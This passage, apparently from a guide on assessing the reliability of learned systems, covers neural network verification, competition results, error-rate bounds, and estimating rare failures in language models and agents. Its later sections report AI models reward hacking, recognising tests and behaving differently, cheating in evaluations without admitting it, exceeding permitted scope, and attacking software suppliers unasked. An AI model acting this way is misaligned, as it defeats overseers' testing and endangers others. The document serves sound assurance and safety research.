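h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = h₁ − h₂

The requirement is that y never exceeds 0.6. The simplest check finds the range of each neuron separately. Since h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, this gives an upper bound on y of 1 − 0 = 1. That bound is too high to prove the requirement, but y can't actually reach it, because h₁ is 1 only when x is 1, and then h₂ is 0.5.

*Bound propagation* with straight lines keeps track of this connection. Between −1 and 1, h₁ never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. For any slope α between 0 and 1, h₂ never falls below α(x − 0.5). Hence

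y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5).

With α = 0.5, x cancels out and the bound is 0.75. With α = 0 the bound would be 1, so the verifier searches for the best slope.

A bound of 0.75 is still too high, so the verifier splits the problem at x = 0, where h₁ changes from zero to x. If x is negative, both neurons and y are zero. If x is positive, h₁ equals x, and α = 1 gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both halves satisfy the requirement, so the proof is complete. This combination of splitting and bounding is called *branch and bound*.

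If the limit were 0.4, the search could instead find a counterexample, such as x = 0.5. The third possible outcome is a timeout. Each neuron that can switch between zero and a positive value inside the region may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. A verifier can finish only if its bounds settle most of them early.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers every year in the VNN-COMP competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, some of which appear in the table. The main track had 3,373 tasks.

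| Tool | Tasks solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Vibecheck came second although its developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write it over two months.

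The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier called VGGNet16, was used in only 18 tasks, and the regions in some of them allowed only one pixel to change, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless one also knows the size of the region.

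The 94% isn't an estimate of how often verification would succeed on a new product either. The people who proposed the tasks often removed the easy ones. For two image networks, they left out every photograph that a basic method could verify. Other tasks came from networks that developers had trained to make proofs easier.

### Why local proofs do not give an error rate

One set of tasks came from six such image classifiers. Before the competition, the proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no change within the radius can alter the answer.

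| Images and radius | Network | Correct answers | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The first network got 16.5% of the test images wrong, and thousands of proofs did not change that figure. Each proof covers only slightly altered copies of one old photograph, but the next demand will be a new photograph, which will hardly ever match an old one to within two brightness steps at every pixel. For new photographs, the assessor has to estimate certified accuracy from a sample, like any other proportion, and the same limits on sample size apply.

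A network can also be locally robust when its answer is wrong. It passes the test if it classifies a pedestrian as a shadow throughout the region. Competition organisers and developers usually avoid this by starting from images that the network classifies correctly, but they still have to assume that every image in the region has the same correct answer.

Training for provable robustness can also reduce accuracy. The nearest-neighbour classifier described earlier, based on the DINOv2 representation, had an error rate of 0.9% on CIFAR-10, though some of its advantage in accuracy comes from DINOv2's prior training on other images. An assessor who worries more about ordinary errors than about attackers might reasonably choose the classifier without proofs.

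### From proved regions to an error rate

Zhao and colleagues use a network with one input to illustrate how robustness proofs could support a bound on the error rate. Suppose the input lies between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely. Developers check the network's answers at 48 points, and a verifier proves that each answer stays the same within 0.01 on either side. If the intervals don't overlap, they cover 96% of the range. The network can be wrong only in the other 4%, so its error rate is at most ε = 0.04.

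This bound assumes that the verifier is right and that every value in an interval has the same correct answer as its midpoint. Zhao and colleagues include doubt about such assumptions in 1 − θ, so the result has the familiar form P(G ≤ ε) = θ. They leave open how to estimate θ rigorously.

Real demands are rarely spread evenly, so a more general method divides the input space into small cells and weights each one by how often it occurs. Zhao and others proposed this approach in 2021, and Dong and others took it up in 2022. The error rate is the sum

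G = Σ O(c) × λ(c),

where O(c) is the probability that a demand falls in cell c, and λ(c) is the proportion of demands in that cell that the network gets wrong. A correct proof for the whole cell makes λ(c) zero. For other cells, the assessor can estimate λ(c) by sampling or assume the worst value, 1.

Suppose a network at the level crossing reads the distance and speed of an approaching train and must lower the barrier if the train could arrive within 40 seconds. The developers divide each input's range into 200 steps, which gives 40,000 cells.

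| Type of cell | Share of demands | Highest proportion of errors | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| On the 40-second border; 10,000 samples without an error | 0.9% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Some errors found | 0.09% | 2% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Not examined | 0.01% | 100% | 10⁻⁴ |
| All | 100% | | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

Border cells need sampling because they contain demands with different correct answers, so a robustness proof there would show that the network gets some of them wrong. But more than four-fifths of the total comes from unexamined cells.

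The developers also have to justify the 0.01%, which they could do by recording real trains and checking that none falls in an unexamined cell. By the test-length formula, that takes about 46,000 trains at 99% confidence. The method therefore still needs a large sample of real demands, but the developers don't have to label all of them, which would save considerable work if people had to supply the labels.

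The sample is unnecessary if the proofs cover every possible input. The network then satisfies the requirement under any operational profile, and the assessor can again claim that it is fault-free with respect to that requirement. One set of competition tasks, cersyve, requires proofs of this kind for networks that certify the safety of a control system in every state within set limits. These networks have two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

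### Too many cells

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 200 steps for each input, a network with two inputs has 40,000 cells, and one with five has 3.2 × 10¹¹. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so dividing the range of each into only two halves gives about 10⁹²⁵ cells. Even a million photographs would leave nearly all of them empty, and the assessor couldn't tell which of the empty cells future demands will fall in.

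Real photographs occupy only a tiny part of this space, so one can try to describe them with fewer numbers. Several competition tasks do this with an image generator. In one task, the generator draws the road ahead from five numbers. The first sets the distance to a vehicle, and the other four control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two networks as a single network with five inputs and tries to prove that the estimated distance stays close to the true distance.

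Such a proof covers every picture the generator can produce for the chosen range of inputs. The remaining doubt is whether the real camera will capture something the generator never produces, such as a vehicle lying on its side. To estimate the share of demands that involve such scenes, the assessor again needs a sample from the real camera.

### Proving overall accuracy from the inside

A different kind of proof gives a lower bound on accuracy over a whole distribution of inputs, which is much closer to what an assessor needs. It uses *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out what a network's parameters compute. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on small transformers, the type of network used in language models. These had one layer and were trained to pick the largest number in a list.

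The obvious proof is to run the network on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, this takes about 17 million runs, which is feasible for a computer. With lists of 20, it would take more than 10³⁶ runs.

An explanation of the network can shorten the proof. Suppose the researchers find that the network gives most weight to the largest number in the list and then copies it. A program can check how much more weight the network gives the larger number in each of the 4,096 ordered pairs, and then calculate how much the rest of a list could interfere at worst. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the network's parameters and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A more accurate explanation gives a better bound or a shorter proof. The same paper lists later work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024)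 and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

A shorter proof usually ignores some details, which weakens the bound. After the researchers have explained the main pattern in the parameters, small numbers with no apparent structure remain. Suppose 64 of them can each shift a result by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, the total shift is typically about 0.8, but a proof has to allow for the worst case of 6.4. These allowances grow with each step of the calculation. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle. They also could not shorten much of the part of the proof about copying the chosen number.

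They suggest replacing the worst-case allowances with estimates of what typically happens. That might help with larger networks, but the result would no longer be a proof, and an assessor would have to add to 1 − θ the chance that the estimate is wrong. The method also needs a precise definition of the input distribution, which is easy to give for lists of numbers but which nobody has for the view from a level crossing.

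### When the installed network differs from the proof

A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved holds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains why this is difficult to guarantee for a deployed network. Computers store most fractions and very large numbers only approximately, and they round after each step, so the result can depend on the number format and the order of the steps.

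In the common 32-bit format, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, the result is 1. Two chips can add the same numbers in different orders, so a proof about one may not hold for the other.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) adds that the usual file formats for networks hide such details from the verifier. Tools that analyse the actual code could account for these details but don't scale well to large networks. Developers therefore either verify an idealised network with infinite precision or rely on testing. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding for another type of certificate, which relies on a bound on how quickly the output can change as the input changes.

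The competition organisers ran into this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples violated the requirement on one computer but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once under an exact rule and once under a looser rule that also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. Under the exact rule, six of the seven tools had 6,432 accepted proofs in total, excluding the tool whose developer acknowledges that its proofs are unsound. The looser rule removed 51 of these proofs (about 0.8%) because another tool had found a counterexample within the tolerance.

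In 2026 the organisers stopped using near misses to overturn proofs. Two tools can now give opposite answers to the same task and both receive full points, so the wrong results in the 2026 table exclude these disagreements. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the new rule is a compromise.

Rounding alone should have little effect on the error rate, since it usually matters only for the few inputs whose output is almost exactly at the limit. But attackers can look for those inputs. The network's supplier could even include a calculation like the one above, so that a hidden switch stays off in the verifier and turns on in the product.

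Ordinary bugs in a verifier can do more damage, because they can hide a whole region of wrong answers. In most tasks nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. They therefore include some tasks with known answers, such as SoundnessBench, a set in which every network has a hidden counterexample that common search methods are likely to miss. Any proof reported for these networks is probably due to a bug. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that an independent program can check, which some provers for conventional software already produce.

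Until then, an assessor can run two unrelated verifiers on each cell and test the installed network on random inputs from the proved cells. A single wrong answer would show a fault in the proofs, the labels or the installation. If developers compress the network to fit a smaller chip after the proof, they should verify the compressed version.

### The expected error rate after an error-free test

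Suppose the evidence from verification and training supports P(G ≤ ε) = θ, and the network then processes n new inputs from the operational profile without an error. The assessor wants the highest expected error rate consistent with both this prior and the error-free run.

As with conventional software, the least favourable prior has two points. It puts θ at ε, the highest value the claim allows, and the remaining 1 − θ at some higher error rate q. By Bayes' rule, the expected error rate after the test is

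R = [θε(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)q(1 − q)ⁿ] / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ].

Subtracting ε from both sides leaves only the part that comes from the doubt:

R − ε = (1 − θ)(q − ε)(1 − q)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ].

Dropping the second term of the denominator makes the right-hand side larger. The ratio (1 − q)/(1 − ε) is at most 1 − (q − ε), so what remains is no more than (1 − θ)/θ times u(1 − u)ⁿ, where u = q − ε. As shown earlier for fault-free software, u(1 − u)ⁿ never exceeds 1/(en), where e is 2.718. This gives

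R ≤ ε + (1 − θ) / (θ × e × n).

For θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁵ and n = 10,000, the second term is 0.1/(0.9 × 2.718 × 10,000), or 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the bound is 1.41 × 10⁻⁵. Searching for the exact worst q gives 1.39 × 10⁻⁵, with q at about 1.14 × 10⁻⁴.

For θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻³ and n = 1,000, the second term is 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ and the bound is 1.04 × 10⁻³. Before the test, the 10% doubt allowed an expected error rate of about 10%, and the test has removed nearly all of that effect. But the bound can't fall below ε, so even a million inputs without an error would leave it at 10⁻³.

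The table shows the exact results for other values of θ.

| θ | Before the test | ε = 10⁻⁵, 10,000 inputs | ε = 10⁻³, 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 50% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.28 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.7 | about 30% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.14 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.9 | about 10% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.04 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.99 | about 1% | 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.004 × 10⁻³ |

In the last column, θ has little effect on the result after the test. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the result by about a fifth, whereas reducing ε would lower the result almost in proportion. In the column for ε = 10⁻⁵, the same change in θ lowers the result by almost three-quarters.

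The formula also shows when more testing stops being worthwhile. With θ = 0.9, the two terms are equal after about 4,100 inputs if ε is 10⁻⁵ and after about 41 if ε is 10⁻³. Beyond several times that number, an assessor gains more from evidence for a smaller ε. The assessor can also drop the prior and use the test alone. A million inputs without an error support an error rate below 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence.

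For the network that controls the barrier, ε was 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose the assessor allows 1% for the sampling on the border, 1% for the record of trains, 3% for the verifier and the installation, and 5% for changes in traffic. These total 10%, so θ = 0.9, and 10,000 further trains without an error would give an expected error rate of at most 1.26 × 10⁻⁴.

These results assume that someone would notice every error. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the people checking the 10,000 answers share a blind spot with the network, and that this blind spot could affect up to one demand in 1,000. The test cannot reveal the resulting errors, so they add 0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ to the expected error rate. In the example with ε = 10⁻⁵, that raises the result from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵.

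### When the test finds errors

The statement P(G ≤ ε) = θ is poorly suited to learned components, most of which will eventually make an error. It allows the error rate to be zero, so a single error raises the bound on the expected error rate to practically 100%, for the same reason as with conventional software.

For a learned component, the assessor can often justify a lower limit on the error rate as well. If at least one demand in a million is so ambiguous that any classifier would get it wrong, the error rate cannot be below 10⁻⁶. The assessor can then assign probability θ to the error rate being between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵.

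After one error in 10,000 inputs, the least favourable prior assigns probability θ to an error rate of 10⁻⁶, where an error is least likely, and 1 − θ to some rate q above 10⁻⁵. Each rate's weight is its prior probability multiplied by x(1 − x)⁹⁹⁹⁹, where x is the rate. For θ = 0.9, the q that gives the highest expected error rate is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. The weights are 0.9 × 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ = 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ for the low rate and 0.1 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for the high one. The high rate has a posterior probability of about 57%, and the expected error rate is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴.

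| θ | No errors in 10,000 | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.9 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.99 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

With θ = 0.9, one error makes the result about 14 times worse. The network would need to process nearly 57,000 inputs in total, with no further errors, to bring the result back to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. A higher θ helps considerably after one error but much less after two, because two errors in 10,000 inputs would be very unlikely if the claim were true.

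After two errors, the worst-case results are several times the observed rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, because the assessor has not specified how bad the network would be if the claim were false. The prior then adds little to the test, which on its own supports an error rate below 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence. The developers would do better to find out what the two inputs that caused errors have in common. If they retrain the network to correct the errors, the proofs and the 10,000 results apply only to the old version.

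## Apply the reasoning to language models and agents

The networks discussed so far had narrow jobs, and a person could usually tell whether each answer was right. A *language model* responds in text to almost any request, or *prompt*, and nobody can write down the right response to all of them. An *agent* is a language model that also works through tasks in many steps, for example by running programs. An assessor can still define a failure rate for either one by choosing a harmful behaviour and a deployment, such as giving usable instructions for a poison gas during a year of public chat.

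Chance enters twice. Users determine which prompt arrives, and the model usually picks each token at random from a list of probabilities, so the same prompt can get a harmless response today and a harmful one tomorrow. If O(x) is the probability that prompt x arrives and p(x) is the probability that the model then shows the behaviour, the failure rate is

G = Σ O(x) × p(x).

The second factor was either 0 or 1 for a deterministic classifier, but it is rarely exactly 0 for a language model, because the model gives every token a nonzero probability. An assessor therefore can't claim that a language model is fault-free, only that it is quasi-fault-free for a stated number of prompts.

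### What a clean test leaves open

The test-length formula applies to prompts drawn at random from the deployment. Language models receive billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). The table shows what a test with no failures would mean for a service that answers one billion queries a day.

| Prompts tested | Highest rate at 99% confidence | Occurrences per day at that rate |
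|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.6 million |
| 100,000 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 46,000 |
| 10 million | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 460 |
| 1 billion | 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 |

If a single occurrence would be a catastrophe, a 90% chance of a year without one requires a rate of at most 2.9 × 10⁻¹³. Showing this by testing alone would take 1.6 × 10¹³ trials without an occurrence, or about 44 years of the service's traffic.

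A prior doesn't help much at this scale. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most ε = 10⁻⁶, and 100,000 trials produce no occurrences. By the bound in the previous section, the expected rate is at most 1.41 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1,400 occurrences a day. About 400 of those come from the 10% doubt and the rest come from ε, so the assessor needs evidence for a much smaller ε.

One response per prompt also shows little about p(x). Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. But when the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 of its responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

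An automatic judge decided which responses were harmful, and at these sample sizes its errors matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of the requests. But the low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge wrongly flagged fewer than about one in 50,000. If it was as accurate on Llama's responses, most of the 74% reflects responses that were actually harmful.

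### Using yesterday's traffic to test tomorrow's model

Before releasing a model, a company can test it on its previous model's traffic as a stand-in for future traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI cut off real conversations after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. Another model then graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader measured how often each kind occurred in deployment.

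Across three GPT-5-series releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how training rewards it. The simulation gave 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors arose because the simulated tools and software differed from the real ones. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

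An assessor can use this record to form a prior. If a new kind of misbehaviour is like the 20 earlier ones, there is about a 5% chance that its forecast will be worse than all of theirs. A forecast of one in 100,000 would then support 95% confidence that the real rate is at most 21 in 100,000. The assessor should be somewhat less confident than that, because all 20 forecasts concern one model and share one simulation.

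The method becomes uninformative when a behaviour is too rare to appear in the sample, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about 0.003%. On a service with a billion daily prompts, misbehaviour just below that threshold would happen almost 30,000 times a day.

### Making the failure common, then correcting for it

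*Importance sampling* can estimate much smaller rates. The tester alters the model so that it produces harmful responses more often, samples from the altered model, and weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful response once in 100,000 samples and the altered model gives it once in 100. Each harmful response from the altered model then has a weight of 1/1,000. A thousand samples from the altered model contain about ten harmful responses, so the estimate is 10 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 10⁻⁵, which matches the original model's rate. A thousand samples from the original model would almost certainly have contained none.

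Angell and colleagues altered their models by shifting the internal activations. With 1,000 samples per request, most of their estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The altered model may rarely fail in one of the ways the original model does. Suppose the original model also gives a second harmful response once in 10,000 times, but the altered model gives it only once in a million. The true rate of harmful responses is now 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. In 999 out of 1,000 such tests, the second response never appears, and the estimate is about eleven times too low. In the remaining test, it appears with a weight of 100, and the estimate is about 900 times too high. The method is correct on average, but it usually underestimates the rate.

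*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and tries to reduce it by adjusting the altered model's parameters step by step. Even when the estimate looks stable, an assessor still can't tell whether something is missing.

The estimates also depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request in 25 ordinary ways. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful response rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. Nobody could check the smaller estimate, since 10,000 ordinary samples provide almost no information about rates far below 10⁻⁴. Even if it is right, the rate in use depends on how many people choose the worse wording. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, which estimates how often 12 models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, also found large differences between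 prompt distributions.

### Estimating from internal activations

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability of a rare failure without finding an example of it. They used transformers with one, two or four layers that always output their most likely token, so only the input was random. They estimated how often random input would produce one particular token. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion samples, lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

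Their main activation method records the model's internal state just before the output and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent, so any first part can be combined with any second. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method estimates the rare token's probability as the fraction of these that would produce the token.

Importance sampling was more accurate in this comparison. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that use activations because an output's probability can be easy to estimate even when finding an input that produces it is infeasible. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a good cryptographic hash function produce a chosen output, but we can estimate that output's probability by treating the function's outputs as random.

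*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same small models. Its method breaks a rare failure into a series of likelier stages. For example, nine stages that each have a one in ten probability multiply to 10⁻⁹. At each stage, the method keeps the internal states closest to producing the token and generates variations of them. Its estimates were usually closer to the truth than those of the older activation method, which tends to overestimate. But overestimating is the safer error, and the older method did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily.

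Parulekar and Liu say their method does not formally certify safety. It relies on an assumed distribution of internal states, and some of the states it finds may not correspond to any possible text. Nobody has shown that either activation method works on a model of commercial size. The other mathematical approaches don't certify the safety of such a model either, because generalisation bounds for text generators limit only the average loss per token, and compact proofs have covered only very small transformers.

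### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A small evaluation can also help forecast the results of a larger one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured p(x) for each prompt and fitted a line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that if the highest p(x) is 10⁻ᵏ, k should shrink by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

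In a simplified example, the worst of 100 prompts has a p(x) of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 for 10,000 and 1.78 for 100,000, where the worst prompt would succeed 1.7% of the time. The forecast is sensitive to individual prompts, and if the worst of the 1,000 had a p(x) of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.3%.

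Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten.

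An assessor using a forecast that is too low a third of the time can claim θ = 0.66 at best. A safety margin would raise θ, but a factor of ten is clearly not enough to reach 99%. In most of the experiments, p(x) was only the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which is easy to calculate but a poor substitute for the probability of "useful instructions". When Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses instead, their predictions of whether the worst p(x) would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

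The longest forecasts extended to about a thousand times as many prompts as the evaluation, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue, but they tested only Claude models from 2024 and kept the type of prompt the same.

### Arguing from training to a low error rate

The evidence so far comes from testing a finished model. An assessor might instead argue, as with conventional software, that a good process leaves few errors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines such an argument for an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. In *debate*, one AI system points out flaws in another's answers, which helps a human judge them, and training rewards the winner.

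The argument has four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate means it is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest in use, and its work can tolerate some errors. The aim is therefore a low error rate, as in P(G ≤ ε) = θ, not perfection.

The argument depends largely on two premises. The first is that the agent shows enough of its possible behaviour during training, because training can correct only behaviour that occurs. If an agent would commit sabotage in one training task in a million, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 tasks contain no example to correct. An agent that deliberately withheld such behaviour during training would also provide no examples, however long the training lasted.

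The second premise is that training continues while the agent is in use, so new kinds of task don't raise the error rate. This works only if someone notices the errors. If checkers catch one error in ten, the agent will make nine errors, on average, before the first one they catch, and those nine must not include a catastrophic one.

A low average error rate is also less reassuring if the agent can choose when to err. Suppose an agent with an error rate of 10⁻³ performs 100,000 tasks, of which 1,000 are critical. It makes about 100 errors. If they fall at random, about one affects a critical task, but a saboteur could make all 100 on critical tasks. The paper concludes that the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

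### How confident to be in a safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to assign a probability to the main claim of a safety case. They applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model cannot help with cyber attacks. They found it difficult to quantify their confidence, although trying to do so could improve the case.

For the lowest-level claims, they propose a *Delphi* exercise in which language models fill all the expert roles. The models make separate estimates, see each other's reasons and revise. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but not necessarily more accurate, since models with similar training may make the same mistake.

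Doubts about separate claims add up, as in Rushby's budget for a formal proof. If an assessor has 95% confidence in each of ten lower-level claims, the total doubt could be 50%. To reach θ = 0.9 with ten claims, the average doubt per claim can be no more than 1%, unless the assessor can show that the doubts overlap.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for AI alignment mostly justify a system after its developers have built it. Other safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

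### When the model recognises a test

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. If a model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in all of those, 46,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 4,600. If it recognises every test, they provide no evidence, just like the perfectly correlated tests described earlier.

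Test recognition affects the expected rate much as the shared blind spot did in the previous section. A 5% chance that the model recognised every test and misbehaves on one real prompt in 10,000 adds 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the rate, several times the 1.41 × 10⁻⁶ calculated above.

Real conversations give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues found about as many signs of evaluation awareness in their simulated deployments as in real traffic, and far more in traditional evaluations. But they could count only visible signs of awareness. The UK AI Security Institute reports that every model it tested for cheating in cyber evaluations tried to cheat. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and didn't reliably admit it when asked. A lack of visible signs is therefore weak evidence that a model took the test for real use. OpenAI's system card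 for GPT-6 Astra also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results.

### Actions that fail together, and models that change

An agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, but the whole run is a better unit to count as a demand than each action. This is because an agent that has overstepped once seems more likely to do so again in the same run. In one set of 122 test runs, the UK AI Security Institute found 19 cases where an agent went beyond the permitted scope. Seventeen came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 17 cases had fallen at random among the Mythos runs, they would have affected about 14 runs instead of nine. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%.

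Models also change too often to accumulate a long record. The four GPT-5-series deployments that Williams and colleagues studied all took place between August 2025 and March 2026. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

For changes of that size, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. If an assessor took 84% as the probability that a predicted improvement is real, the remaining 16% would make up most of the bound given earlier for replaced systems. Before any tests of the new model, its worst-case chance of failure on the first demand would be about 16%. Assuming that nothing would change gave forecasts about as good overall as the simulation's, so the old record is still useful, but it cannot replace tests of the new model.

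### Measured failure rates of agents

Two recent tests compare GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In the first, OpenAI simulated its own employees' coding tasks and counted flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. In the second, the UK AI Security Institute used a simulation to test whether the agents would, without being asked, attack software suppliers outside the scope of their task. The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

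| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags per simulated coding task | 0.13% | 0.063% |
| Simulated runs with an unrequested attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did twice as well as Sol in the first test and more than four times worse in the second. The tests present different situations and count different behaviour, so neither percentage is the model's overall failure rate, and an improvement in one setting may not carry over to another. Even within the coding tasks, Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials.

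Both rates are far too high for a claim of near-perfection to make sense. At 29.2% per run, an agent has only a 3% chance of completing ten runs without an attack. The coding rate is much lower, but it still gives a 47% chance of at least one serious flag in 1,000 tasks. If the true rate were 10⁻⁴, OpenAI should have seen about five flags for Astra, and 34 would have been practically impossible. Unless most of the flags were false alarms, no reasonable prior could justify a claim of 10⁻⁴ for those tasks. The assessor should use the measured rate and ask what else could stop the agent when it oversteps.

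## Pair a complex channel with a simple one that may be fault-free

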